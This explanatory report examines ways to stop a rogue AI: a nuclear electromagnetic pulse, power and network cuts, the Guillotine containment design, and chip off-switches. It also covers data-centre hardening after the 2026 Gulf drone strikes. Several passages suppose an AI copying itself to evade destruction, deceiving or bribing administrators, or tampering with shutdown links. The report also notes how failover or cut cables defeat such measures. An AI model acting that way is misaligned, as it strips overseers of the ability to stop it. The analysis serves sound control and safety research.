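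Reducing the benchmark field to 8,000 volts per metre takes about 16 dB of shielding, more than the 10 dB an ordinary concrete building provides. But a reactor building has far thicker walls and more steel, so the 10 dB rule of thumb is a poor guide. The task force called the Sandia study faulty on more than a dozen assumptions, and the staff objected, reasonably, that it gave no basis for this. But the task force is right to want stronger tests. The staff tested two facilities at low level, which is adequate for measuring the shielding of walls but cannot show whether insulation would break down, as it did in some of the Soviet generators in 1962.

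Both sides agree that no US plant has to meet the military standard, because federal rules do not require owners to defend against attack by an enemy state. They also agree that plants need to store only seven days' worth of diesel, and the staff accept that supplies after that need to be more certain. So part of the dispute is about who should prepare for a long blackout, rather than what the pulse would do to a control panel.

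The staff's optimism does not easily extend to data centres. The NRC is satisfied if a reactor shuts down and stays cool, but a data centre's owner wants the machines to keep running, which demands far more of the power supply and cooling.

### An AI data centre built to these rules

The owner could shield each rack or the whole hall. Shielding single cabinets works well when only a few machines matter, according to the National Coordinating Center for Communications, but an AI data centre has many rows of cabinets. A shielded hall would be easier to test and would let staff swap processors freely. The owner could also combine the two, getting 30 dB of shielding from the building and another 50 dB from cabinets around the most sensitive equipment. Luzetsky reports that metal enclosures can average about 100 dB. He promotes a composite he helped develop, which he says matches an aluminium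 enclosure at about a quarter of the weight.

Cooling would cause more trouble than the racks. The evaporative coolers and their pumps and fans have to stay outside the shield, so they need their own protection. If they failed, the racks would soon overheat even if the shield were intact. Vents narrow enough to block radiation from portable electromagnetic weapons also restrict airflow, so the whole vent array has to be larger. Liquid cooling needs less air but more pipes. The formula for a tube's width assumes that the tube contains air. Filling it with water lowers the frequency below which it blocks radiation about ninefold, so engineers would have to allow for this when designing the coolant pipes.

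Data-centre operators like backup generators to start automatically when the grid fails. The Center advises against connecting generators to the grid for this purpose without very good surge protection, because the pulse could travel down the power line and destroy their electronics. Batteries have to supply power until the generators take over. Cheap battery supplies can take 25 milliseconds to switch over and let voltage spikes through in the meantime. The better kind keeps the battery in the circuit all the time, but E3, the slow last phase of the pulse, can still affect it by causing transformers to distort the mains power.

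The requirement for 30 days of protected power looks hardest to meet. The New Carlisle site, at an estimated 751 megawatts, would use about 540,000 megawatt-hours in that time. If diesel generators produce 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, the site would have to store about 135 million litres of fuel. A site that large would need its own on-site power station instead. Natural gas has the advantage of not conducting a pulse, but some pipelines depend on electric compressors, which could stop if the grid failed.

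The grid might be down for a long time. The guidelines' planning figure for E3 is 85 volts per kilometre, or 8,500 volts along 100 km of power line pointing in the worst direction. This voltage drives slowly varying currents through the transformers at each end, and Stuckenberg and colleagues warn that replacing damaged transformers could take months. A data centre with a week's fuel would then stop when the fuel ran out, even if its processors were undamaged.

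In its guidelines, the National Coordinating Center for Communications expects Level 3 protection to cost far less than 1% of the total system at many sites, and Level 4 between 1% and 5% if the owner plans it from the start. For a hypothetical $10 billion data centre, Level 3 would cost under $100 million and Level 4 $100 million to $500 million. These percentages are for infrastructure in general. The cost of steel and filters depends on the size of the hall and its power supply, not on the price of the processors, so the share for an AI site could be higher or lower. The guidelines' two main authors know the subject well, since one led the Pentagon programme that wrote the military standard and the other founded a company that models pulse effects, but an owner would want a second estimate. The owner would also keep paying after construction, because every new cable through the wall needs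 a filter and another test.

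## RAND's 2025 assessment of a nuclear pulse against a rogue AI

Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote his November 2025 paper because people kept proposing drastic ways to stop a rogue AI without working out whether they were possible. Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (January 2026) that Vermeer wondered, "Could we actually do that?" The proposals were to detonate nuclear weapons in space and destroy the AI's computers with the resulting electromagnetic pulse, to shut down the internet, and to release a second AI against the first.

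Vermeer assumed an extreme emergency in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and the authorities have concluded that it is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. The AI is embedded in important systems, can affect the physical world, and can keep running without people to maintain it. He then considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, which excluded cutting the power to particular data centres. These limits ruled out most of the gentler alternatives, so the comparison was about as favourable to a nuclear pulse as it could be.

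He took much of the physics from Savage and colleagues. Gruetzemacher was one of his two peer reviewers, so his and Gruetzemacher's writings on AI emergencies are not entirely independent.

Vermeer argues that the plan could work only if the pulse did enough damage to the computers, the United States had enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them, the attack harmed the AI more than it harmed humanity, and other nuclear powers did not fire back.

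### Damage to the computers

The plan relies on E1, the fast first phase of the pulse, to destroy electronics directly. E1 has high power but carries very little energy. At the benchmark peak of 50,000 volts per metre, Savage and colleagues put it at 0.115 joules per square metre. A data hall with a roof of 10,000 square metres would receive about 1,150 joules, which a site drawing 751 megawatts uses in 1.5 microseconds. With so little energy, the pulse can destroy a building full of servers only by reaching parts so small that a little energy destroys them, or by starting short circuits through which the servers' own power supplies do the damage.

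A pulse may also crash a server without breaking it. E1 lasts for many processor clock cycles and can put false signals on all the wires at once. But designers can add a watchdog circuit, which detects a crash and restarts the machine. Vermeer would accept disruption instead of damage if it hindered the AI enough. A few minutes of rebooting would probably not be enough against an AI with copies on other continents.

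The shielding that Vermeer expects from the buildings is a bigger obstacle. In the National Coordinating Center's model, 30 decibels of shielding prevented all damage to network equipment. Extra bombs would achieve nothing against that much shielding unless the AI's equipment were more delicate than the equipment in the model.

Vermeer also mentions the protection against static electricity in modern devices, and experiments by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in which buildings and surge protectors reduced the damage. EDTF (2019), the Air University task force that also argued with the NRC about reactors, objected that the institute's tests gave much lower failure rates for the grid's protective relays than earlier tests for the US EMP Commission. The American grid has more than a million of these relays, and engineers can test them on a bench. If specialists cannot agree on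 how often a relay fails, nobody should be confident about the effect on a whole data centre, especially since the plan could not be tested realistically before the attack.

### How many bombs

A burst at 75 km, close to the best height for a strong field, exposes 2.97 million square kilometres to some E1. That is more than a third of the area of the contiguous United States. But the field is weak in most places, and Savage and colleagues calculate that the average peak across the area is 10.4% of the maximum, or about 5,200 volts per metre. Vittitoe estimates that the field in Honolulu was slightly stronger than that in 1962, when the city lost about 1% of its strings of streetlights.

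Vermeer therefore counted only the places that would get more than 75% of the maximum. From a diagram by Savage and colleagues, he estimated their area at about 100,000 square kilometres per burst. If *A* is the area to cover and *a* is the area that one burst covers strongly enough, the number of bursts is

*N* = *A* / *a*

At 100,000 square kilometres per burst, the contiguous United States, with an area of about 8 million square kilometres, would need 80 bursts, which is within Vermeer's range of 50 to 100. A tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would need 150 bursts, and all of it would need 1,500.

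These figures assume that the strongly affected areas fit together without gaps or overlaps. Even perfect circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would increase the number of bursts by at least 21%, from 80 to about 97 and from 150 to about 181. The real areas are closer to crescents and would probably fit together less well.

Savage and colleagues' figures also provide a check on the 100,000 square kilometres. The root mean square of the peak field (the square root of the average squared field) is 12.4% of the maximum. Suppose that a share *q* of the exposed area gets at least a fraction *f* of the maximum. Those places alone add at least *qf*² to the average squared field, so

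*q* ≤ (0.124 / *f*)²

For *f* = 0.75, *q* is at most 2.7%, or about 81,000 square kilometres. Vermeer's estimate is about right and, if anything, slightly generous. The same formula gives how many fewer bombs would be needed if a weaker field were enough.

| Field needed, as share of maximum | Field outdoors | Largest area per burst | Fewest bursts, contiguous US | Fewest bursts, a tenth of Earth's land |
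|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37,500 V/m | 81,000 km² | 99 | 185 |
| 50% | 25,000 V/m | 183,000 km² | 44 | 82 |
| 25% | 12,500 V/m | 731,000 km² | 11 | 21 |

These are minimums for bursts at 75 km, and the real numbers would be higher. Halving the required field cuts the minimum number of bombs to a quarter, but it also halves the field that reaches the computers. With 20 decibels of shielding, 12,500 volts per metre outdoors becomes 1,250 indoors, so the smaller attack would work only if the equipment were fragile enough to fail at that level.

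Larger bombs would not help much, because a weapon's yield is a poor guide to the strength of its E1. EDTF criticised the power institute for implying that a serious pulse takes a megaton-class weapon. The effect depends on how many warheads of a suitable design the attacker can deliver to the right points. Vermeer assumes the United States has enough, or could get enough, to hit all the data centres in one country, since each is a small target. A worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of warheads.

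### The wait between bursts

The bombs could not all go off together, because each burst ionises the air below it, and that air would weaken the pulse from a nearby burst that followed too soon. A burst at an altitude of 75 km affects the air for more than 900 km in every direction, while the centres of neighbouring 100,000 km² areas would be only about 300 km apart. Neighbouring bursts would therefore interfere with each other, although bursts over different continents would not necessarily do so.

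Vermeer writes that nobody knows how long the wait between bursts would have to be. If it were ten minutes, detonating 80 bursts over the United States one at a time would take about 13 hours. A single pulse gives almost no warning because it reaches the edge of the exposed area within about four milliseconds. A series lasting hours would give the AI time to move its work to places not yet hit, or to disconnect machines and wait.

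EDTF says that several bursts amplify the effects of a pulse. That may be true even if the later pulses are weaker, because they would hit equipment that the earlier ones had damaged.

### Who would suffer more from a blackout

A pulse might cut off power to an AI's processors without damaging them, because power lines run for hundreds of kilometres in the open. EPRI found that E3, the slow last phase of the pulse, could by itself cause voltage collapse across several states or more for some of the target locations it studied. None of its scenarios brought down the grid nationwide.

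An attack on the grid would probably need far fewer bombs than an attack on the servers. If one burst blacked out five states, roughly ten could black out the 48 contiguous states. Vermeer leaves the idea of attacking the grid for future work and treats E3 mainly as a source of collateral damage.

Whether a blackout would stop the AI depends on how much it still needs people. Today's data centres rely on staff, spare parts and fuel deliveries, but the AI in Vermeer's scenario can manage without human maintainers. It might lose some sites and carry on at others with their own power stations, while hospitals and water pumps ran short of electricity within days. As an AI becomes more dangerous, a blackout becomes less likely to hurt it more than it hurts people. Vermeer warns that if the AI survived in shielded robots, or restored itself from backups, the attack would have crippled the equipment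 people needed to fight it.

Estimates of the harm to people vary widely. EPRI Journal's *From Doomsday to Reality* (2017) describes predictions ranging from minimal effects to Peter Pry's 2015 claim to Congress that prolonged grid damage could kill 90% of Americans. The finding that voltage would collapse regionally makes the 90% figure hard to believe for a single burst, but it is less reassuring about Vermeer's plan, which would set off dozens over the same country.

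Smaller warheads might spare some of the long power lines, because yield affects E3 more than E1, but they would still damage the rest of the grid. FERC, the federal energy regulator, lists substation communications among the parts particularly vulnerable to a pulse.

### Retaliation

For the pulse to have a worldwide effect, the United States would have to detonate nuclear weapons over countries that had not agreed to it. Vermeer expects this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war and might provoke even partner nations to respond in kind.

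He suggests that communication with other governments and credible signals of intent could reduce the danger. Both take time, and there is very little of it in his scenario. The other governments would also have to believe that an AI was to blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which players acted as the US president's top security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many players thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and their views about who was behind the attack shaped the international response. A foreign government might suspect that the rogue AI was a pretext, or that the Americans had lost control of their own weapon.

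The wait between bursts makes this worse, because a government that saw the first few detonations would have time to launch its own missiles before the attack reached its territory.

Keating wrote in Vox that a pulse would also require people to still control their governments and armed forces. He doubts that an AI will launch a nuclear weapon any time soon. But it would only need to delay or corrupt the order to fire, and in the scenario he describes, the AI locks people out of key security systems. He adds that the AI would probably know how bad the available options were and could plan accordingly.

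### Cutting the power instead

Vermeer concludes that all four conditions are extremely unlikely to hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack, and that a pulse may not be a viable option. The conditions also conflict. Using more bombs would improve the chance of damaging the computers, but it would require a larger arsenal, hurt more people and look more like all-out war. He still keeps the pulse as an "absolute last resort", particularly against an AI that controls machines in the physical world.

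If the authorities know where the AI is running, Vermeer would prefer that they cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region. This seems sound, because officials can rehearse and reverse a power cut, and no foreign government will mistake it for a missile launch. If they do not know where the AI is running, they cannot aim a few pulses at it either and would have to cover whole continents. A pulse has an advantage only in a few cases, such as a known site that generates its own electricity and that nobody can enter. Conventional weapons might well deal with that site too.

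Cutting the power is not simple, however. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they need.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions and was "heartened" that people in national security had begun to take up the problem. Vermeer considers an extinction-level AI catastrophe unlikely but thinks a loss of control is likely enough to prepare for. His paper recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, so that each could act within its own borders without needing a weapon with worldwide reach.

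### Chips made vulnerable on purpose

Vermeer's remark that long wires pick up more of a pulse has prompted a suggestion online that manufacturers could attach long cables to AI chips so that a pulse would reliably destroy them. This might be cheaper and simpler than building a secure off switch into every chip.

Cables inside a building could plausibly pick up enough of the pulse to damage electronics. In a building with 20 decibels of shielding, a peak outdoor field of 50,000 volts per metre would put up to 5,000 volts on a one-metre wire aligned with the field. The wire would collect only about a thousandth of a joule, but Savage and colleagues think that even very small energies could harm microscopic components. If cables lowered the field needed from 75% of the maximum to 25%, the minimum number of bursts needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's land would fall from 185 to 21.

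Twenty-one nuclear bursts would still invite retaliation and damage the grid. The cables would also pick up interference from nearby equipment and static discharges from technicians' hands, so expensive processors might fail during everyday operation. A criminal with a portable transmitter could exploit the same weakness. The owner, or an AI with a robot or a human helper, could cut the cables off. Existing chips would not have the cables, and a state that feared an American attack would have no reason to add them. An off switch is harder to design but would not require a nuclear explosion.

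### Microwave weapons

High-powered microwave weapons direct strong radio waves at electronics from nearby. Vermeer considered them briefly and excluded them because they would be hard to use on a global scale. That is a reason to leave them out of his paper, but not to rule out using them against a single data centre. An army could test them on real servers beforehand, use them without a nuclear explosion and avoid damaging the rest of the grid.

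Their main weakness is distance, since the power needed to produce a given field grows with the square of the range. Savage and colleagues calculate that a 10-kilowatt radio transmitter produces a peak field of 0.68 volts per metre a mile away. Reaching 50,000 volts per metre at that distance would take about 54 trillion watts with the same antenna, or 11 billion watts with one that concentrated the beam 5,000 times more strongly. At 100 metres, the more focused antenna would need about 42 million watts, and only for the length of a short pulse.

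A weaker field might crash equipment, and microwaves pass through gaps too small to let in most of a nuclear pulse. But a crew that can park within 100 metres of a data centre can probably also reach its power cables, and cutting them has a much more predictable effect. Microwaves would be more useful against a site with its own power station behind a defended fence, where they might disable the cooling system's outdoor pumps and fans.

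## The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf during the first days of the Iran war. Six months earlier, War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025) had warned of physical attacks on such sites while conceding that there was no precedent. The attackers were fighting the United States rather than an AI, but the strikes led to an unusually detailed public record of what happens to a large computing service when an attack destroys part of its hardware.

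### The damage

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, reported in a running log that objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters switched off the building's power, including its generators. Seventeen hours after its first notice, AWS reported power failures at a second UAE site and at one in Bahrain. Drones had hit both UAE buildings directly, and another had come down near the one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

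The National (2026) reported that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on the impaired services. AWS listed more than 100 disrupted services in the UAE, including Bedrock, which customers use to access AI models.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. It is less certain that Iran aimed at Amazon in every case, but Ed Galvin, founder of the research company DC Byte, thinks the choice was no coincidence. Amazon runs its own buildings in the Gulf, which makes them easier to target than the space other American companies rent from local operators.

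AWS divides its data centres in each region, such as the UAE, into at least three groups, called zones, which are some distance apart. It lengthened its forecasts as the weeks passed.

| Date of notice | State of the sites | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One UAE zone without power | Several hours |
| 2 March | Two UAE zones and one Bahrain zone impaired | At least a day |
| 30 April | UAE unreliable, Bahrain unavailable | Several months |
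| 15 September | Data held only in one UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, beyond recovery | No date |

AWS's Bahrain region became unavailable after a second zone failed in April. By September AWS also counted the third UAE zone, which had worked normally in March, among those affected. The attacks were therefore very effective at putting particular buildings out of use.

### Why losing one site need not stop a service

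A cloud service keeps copies of its data in several places. The zones of an AWS region lie within 100 km of each other, and fast cables connect them, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). When one zone stops responding, software sends requests to the others, which need spare machines to handle the extra work. If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the others has to do 50% more. If two fail, the last one has to do three times its usual work.

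Both situations arose in the UAE within a day. After the first zone lost power, AWS's main storage service, S3, kept working normally, as designed. Customers already running their software in several zones were unaffected, but others had trouble setting up replacements. When the second zone failed, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed, and nobody could start a new virtual machine anywhere in the region.

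Zones are good protection against accidents because two accidents rarely coincide. If each of three zones had an independent chance *p* of being out of service, the chance of losing at least two would be

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 1%, that is about 1 in 3,400. But a war can make several zones fail together, and a separation of up to 100 km gives little protection against an attacker who can send drones across the Gulf. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the losses as simultaneous and says they broke the standard recovery plans. The AWS log shows that the losses were 17 hours apart, but the gap hardly helped because the first zone would have needed months of repairs.

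Zones can also depend on each other in ways that customers don't see. The drone near the Bahrain site damaged only one zone, but the software company Kong could not move its service to the other Bahrain zones because essential AWS services there did not respond (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). Its engineers had restored a read-only version by the evening of 2 March.

Moving to another part of the world worked better. AWS reported in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. It gave no numbers, and it has a commercial interest in a reassuring account. Most Bahrain customers had left before the second zone failed in April. After that, workloads still in Bahrain could not be moved, and there was no recovery option for data held only there, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a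 status page from the database company MongoDB. The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* points out that laws in some countries require certain data to stay within the border, which may have left some organisations with less choice.

The number of buildings lost is therefore a poor guide to how much service is lost. According to War on the Rocks, a 2021 fire at a single French site run by OVHcloud took down about 3.6 million websites. The drone damage stayed local, while earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world. Software shared by every site can be a more serious weakness than the buildings.

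### Copying a model and replacing a cluster

An AI company can copy a model far more easily than it can replace the machines that run it. A model is stored as weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would fill 2 terabytes, which fits on one disk. If *S* is the size in bytes and *B* the network speed in bits per second, copying it takes

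*t* = 8*S* / *B*

Copying a 2-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. Destroying a data centre would destroy the model only if the owner had kept every copy there.

Running a copy takes more hardware. If each processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 processors, or about four servers with eight processors each, which is still a small target. Training a frontier model, or running one for millions of people, takes a large cluster like the one at New Carlisle. An attack on such a site could set back training and mass use for a long time, but someone could still run a single copy elsewhere.

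Attackers have since hit AI hardware more directly. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, according to Mint's *Decoded*. The sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia processors, which Russia would struggle to replace under export controls. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation, but their long-term effect on Russian AI is uncertain. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. The United States and Israel also targeted at least two data centres in Tehran, according to Holistic Resilience, a non-profit that tracks air strikes.

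None of these attacks involved an AI trying to survive, so they do not show what one would do. An AI that expected an attack might do better than Amazon's customers by copying itself to other regions beforehand, since some customers in Bahrain waited until it was too late. But it might also do worse, because the customers had accounts and money, AWS engineers helped them to leave, and data-centre operators elsewhere were glad to take them. A rogue AI would have to find processors whose owners wanted to keep it out. A government fighting an AI would also presumably try to destroy every copy of it, which Iran did not try to do to any service.

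### Bunkers and dispersal

Data-centre guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders and offer no defence against missiles, AP reports. Some sites also have blast-proof windows and vehicle barriers, mainly against car bombs. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) gives estimates for building underground from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas and so has little reason to exaggerate the price. Hall put new underground construction in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, twice the cost above ground. A shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, before power, cooling and servers, and any shielding against an electromagnetic pulse would presumably be extra. Building it would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground.

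The largest AI sites would cost much more to bury. Stargate UAE, a campus planned with OpenAI, Nvidia and other partners, is meant to cover 10 square miles and draw 5 gigawatts. If buildings took up a tenth of that area, burying them at Hall's price would cost about $56 billion.

So far there are more plans than commitments to fortify data centres. BolNews, citing Reuters, reported in September that the UAE is considering spreading Stargate across the country, putting some of it underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing interceptors against drones and missiles. AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but its notices don't mention fortification. Few companies are building underground, according to Jones. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told her that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Copies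 protect a model's weights but don't provide a second cluster to train the next model.

### The case for leaving data centres exposed

Each of these measures would also make it harder to stop an AI by force. The firefighters in the UAE cut off both the mains and the generators, which is roughly what an official would do to shut down an AI at a known site, but S3 kept running from the other zones. Software that moves work away from a failed site responds the same way to a fire and a deliberate shutdown, so anyone using a power cut against an AI has to disable that software too or cut power to all the sites at once.

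Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that it is useful for AI projects to be easy to sabotage. If a state seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate other states, or one that it might lose control of, its rivals could disable the project. A state that expects this may hold back. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect spies and hackers to do most of the sabotage. They place strikes on data centres near the top of their list of escalating steps and think such strikes would probably be unnecessary.

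A state could avoid part of this threat by burying its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be even harder. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and rivals could sabotage the site during the long construction, as Ukraine's strike on the unfinished Sberbank site illustrates. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

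Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for the three-to-five-fold delay. Hall's estimate is much lower, but his estimate was for ordinary data centres, and a bunker for the world's largest cluster could well take far longer to build.

Dispersal is a bigger problem for the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues count on AI computing staying concentrated in large sites. If developers learn to train one model across many smaller sites, an attacker will have to find and disable more sites, even if none of them is underground. Training this way is hard today because data moves more slowly between distant sites than within one.

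Hendrycks and colleagues wrote before the war, when a buried AI cluster might have looked like preparation for a grab at dominance. The Gulf attacks have since given operators in the UAE an ordinary reason to build one, so rivals would learn little about an operator's intentions from seeing one. An agreement against fortification would also leave those operators exposed to further drone attacks. States might agree to allow protection against small drones but not against heavy missiles. That would keep out most attackers and leave a major power able to destroy the site, though inspectors would have to judge how much fortification exceeds the limit.

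The scheme also works by deterring governments. It might make a state more careful about building a dangerous AI, but it would do much less against an AI that had already escaped and was running on machines nobody had identified.

### A switch inside the bunker

An owner could reply that a bunker keeps attackers out but still lets staff turn the AI off, using a hand-operated breaker inside. Because few cables pass through a bunker's walls, the site might even be easier to isolate than an ordinary one.

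This is a good answer if the owner notices the danger and wants to act. It does not help if the owner is a government that believes it is winning a race and refuses to stop, which is the case that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues. Its rivals would know that the switch existed but could not use it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches controlled by several states, which could allow a site to be shut down from outside even if it was safe from drones. But if any one state could trigger the switch, it could also shut down a rival's harmless AI, and if all of them had to agree, the state running the AI could refuse.

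A switch in one bunker also leaves copies at other sites running, so the owner would need a switch at every site and a link to use them together. If that link ran through the same network as the AI, the AI might interfere with it. Guillotine, a proposed design for a data centre that can cut off or destroy an AI, builds the means of disconnection into the site itself.

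## Guillotine, a design for a data centre that can cut off or destroy an AI

*Guillotine* (2025), by Mickens, Radway and Netravali, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, bases its design on the hypervisor, a program that lets several other programs share a computer while keeping them apart. Cloud companies use hypervisors to separate their customers. Guillotine would use one to separate a fully trained AI model from everything else.

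The design has four layers. In the hardware layer, the model runs on its own processor cores, and the supervising software runs on separate cores whose memory is not wired to the model's cores. The software layer forwards or refuses every request the model makes to a network, a disk or a graphics processor. The physical layer has switches that can disconnect or destroy the equipment, and a console that administrators use to control them. The legal layer is a set of regulations that would require developers to run dangerous models on such a system.

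Much of this design follows 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, who wanted to combine dissimilar barriers and sorted them into five kinds, including physical isolation. They also graded containment by how much inconvenience researchers would accept. Light containment, such as a firewall, is simple to set up. Heavy containment might mean putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible or letting the AI answer only a few yes-or-no questions, and anyone who used it would fall behind competitors. Medium containment keeps costs within the same order of magnitude, with examples including specialised hardware and outside supervision tested by varied drills.

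Guillotine would count as medium containment if it were cheap enough. Mickens and colleagues accept that it would raise the cost of running a model, but give no figure. They suggest that the law could reward companies for using it by reducing their liability if something still went wrong. In the older plan, Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to shut down an AI caught attacking its container, but didn't say how. The main addition in Guillotine is a physical way to do this.

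### Six levels of isolation

| Level | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model runs normally under supervision | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Probation | The system restricts some inputs or outputs, or keeps more records | Lift the restrictions |
| 3. Severed | The model loses all its connections, but its processors stay on | Restore the connections |
| 4. Offline | All processors lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
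| 5. Decapitation | As level 4, but the switches damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or other means destroys the processors, cables and cooling | Rebuild the site |

At level 3, staff can still examine the model's memory through the supervising cores. At level 4, ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so moving to that level too soon could destroy evidence of what the AI had been doing. But level 3 relies on the supervising software to keep the model cut off, whereas a disconnected cable works without that software. Level 5 mainly delays a restart, because nobody can bring the site back by flipping a switch. Level 6 also destroys any copy of the model stored at the site.

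An electromagnetic pulse set off inside the building would avoid two weaknesses of the nuclear version, since neither distance nor the outer walls would weaken it much. But Mickens and colleagues don't specify a device. A pulse might also just crash some of the machines and leave staff unsure which ones still worked, whereas fire and flooding leave visible damage.

Any three of the seven administrators can move the site to a stricter level, but relaxing the level takes five. The supervising software can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot loosen it. The console and the supervising cores exchange a regular heartbeat signal, and if either side stops receiving it, the site goes to level 4 without a vote. This makes the system fail-safe, but a broken cable between the console and the cores would also shut down the service.

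The proposal has one voting rule for all the stricter levels, so the three votes that put a model on probation could also destroy the data centre. This looks like a mistake, because administrators can reverse probation the same afternoon, unlike destruction. Destruction could require five votes with little loss of safety, because level 4 would keep the model stopped at that site while the administrators debated.

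### How voting changes the risks

A simpler committee illustrates what voting does, using invented numbers. Suppose there are three administrators and any two of them can order a shutdown. If each one independently fails to act in a real emergency with probability *p*, the vote fails when at least two of them do. The formula is the same as for losing two data-centre zones out of three:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

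For *p* = 0.1, the chance of missing an emergency is 0.028. The same formula gives the chance of a false trip, in which at least two administrators order a needless shutdown. It is about 0.0003 if each does so with probability 0.01. Both errors are less likely than with a single administrator, who would miss one emergency in ten and cause a false trip one time in a hundred.

With the same individual error rates, the probability of missing a real emergency under Guillotine's three-out-of-seven rule would be 0.00018, and the probability of a false trip would be 0.00003. All these figures assume that the administrators judge independently, but seven people looking at the same console do not. If a faulty display misled all of them in one emergency out of a hundred, the probability of a miss would rise to about 0.01, more than fifty times the calculated figure.

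The thresholds also protect against administrators whom an AI has deceived or bribed. Four such administrators could not relax the isolation, and the other three could still tighten it. However, three compromised administrators could destroy the site.

Mickens and colleagues don't say how long a vote would take. OpenAI has adopted a different rule since its agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios. When an automated monitor raises an alarm, the staff on duty have to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Staff who can't decide therefore have to pause it, whereas an undecided vote would leave the AI running. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic.

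### Cutting the network or the power

The simplest measure is never to connect the AI to an outside network. This needs no special equipment, and nobody has to act in an emergency. Babcock and colleagues envisaged this for laboratory tests, using a cluster of machines linked to each other but not to the internet. Isolation is a poor fit for a commercial model, which earns money by answering customers or acting on other systems.

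The operator of a connected model can disconnect it when something goes wrong. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to stop the agents' own software and also cut the links between agents and the machines running their models. Disconnecting an agent does not undo its earlier actions. If the agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, someone still has to find out whether the payment went through.

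Doing the same from outside the building is harder. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that officials would have to reach many private companies to block every network path, and that missing one could defeat the effort. They consider cutting off grid electricity the least precise and most costly response. It may also be slow, since backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Switches inside the building can disconnect the batteries and generators too, as firefighters did with the generators in the UAE. This is a reason to install the switches on site, as Guillotine would, whatever powers a government has to order their use.

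Cutting power to the whole building also stops every harmless program running there. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers, recommends finding the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. If the AI is running on a few known processors, switching off only those would spare the other users.

### Switching off individual chips

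In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits into each AI processor. Each circuit controls something simple but essential, such as routing data, and blocks it unless the chip has a valid licence. To renew the licence, the circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authority. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns the signature for the circuit to check. Every renewal uses a new number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

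The authority can stop the chip by no longer signing, so it does not have to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen or shielded chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a common AI processor.

This method is slow because Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault does not stop legitimate users. If the authority refused to renew a three-day licence, a busy chip could run for up to three more days. But the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip is powered up, so a brief power cut would end the licence early and leave the chip unusable after the power returned. Combining a power cut with a refusal to renew would help with Gruetzemacher's worry that restoring the power could restart the emergency.

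The licence system could cause false trips of its own. A design flaw in the circuits might block legitimate use, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

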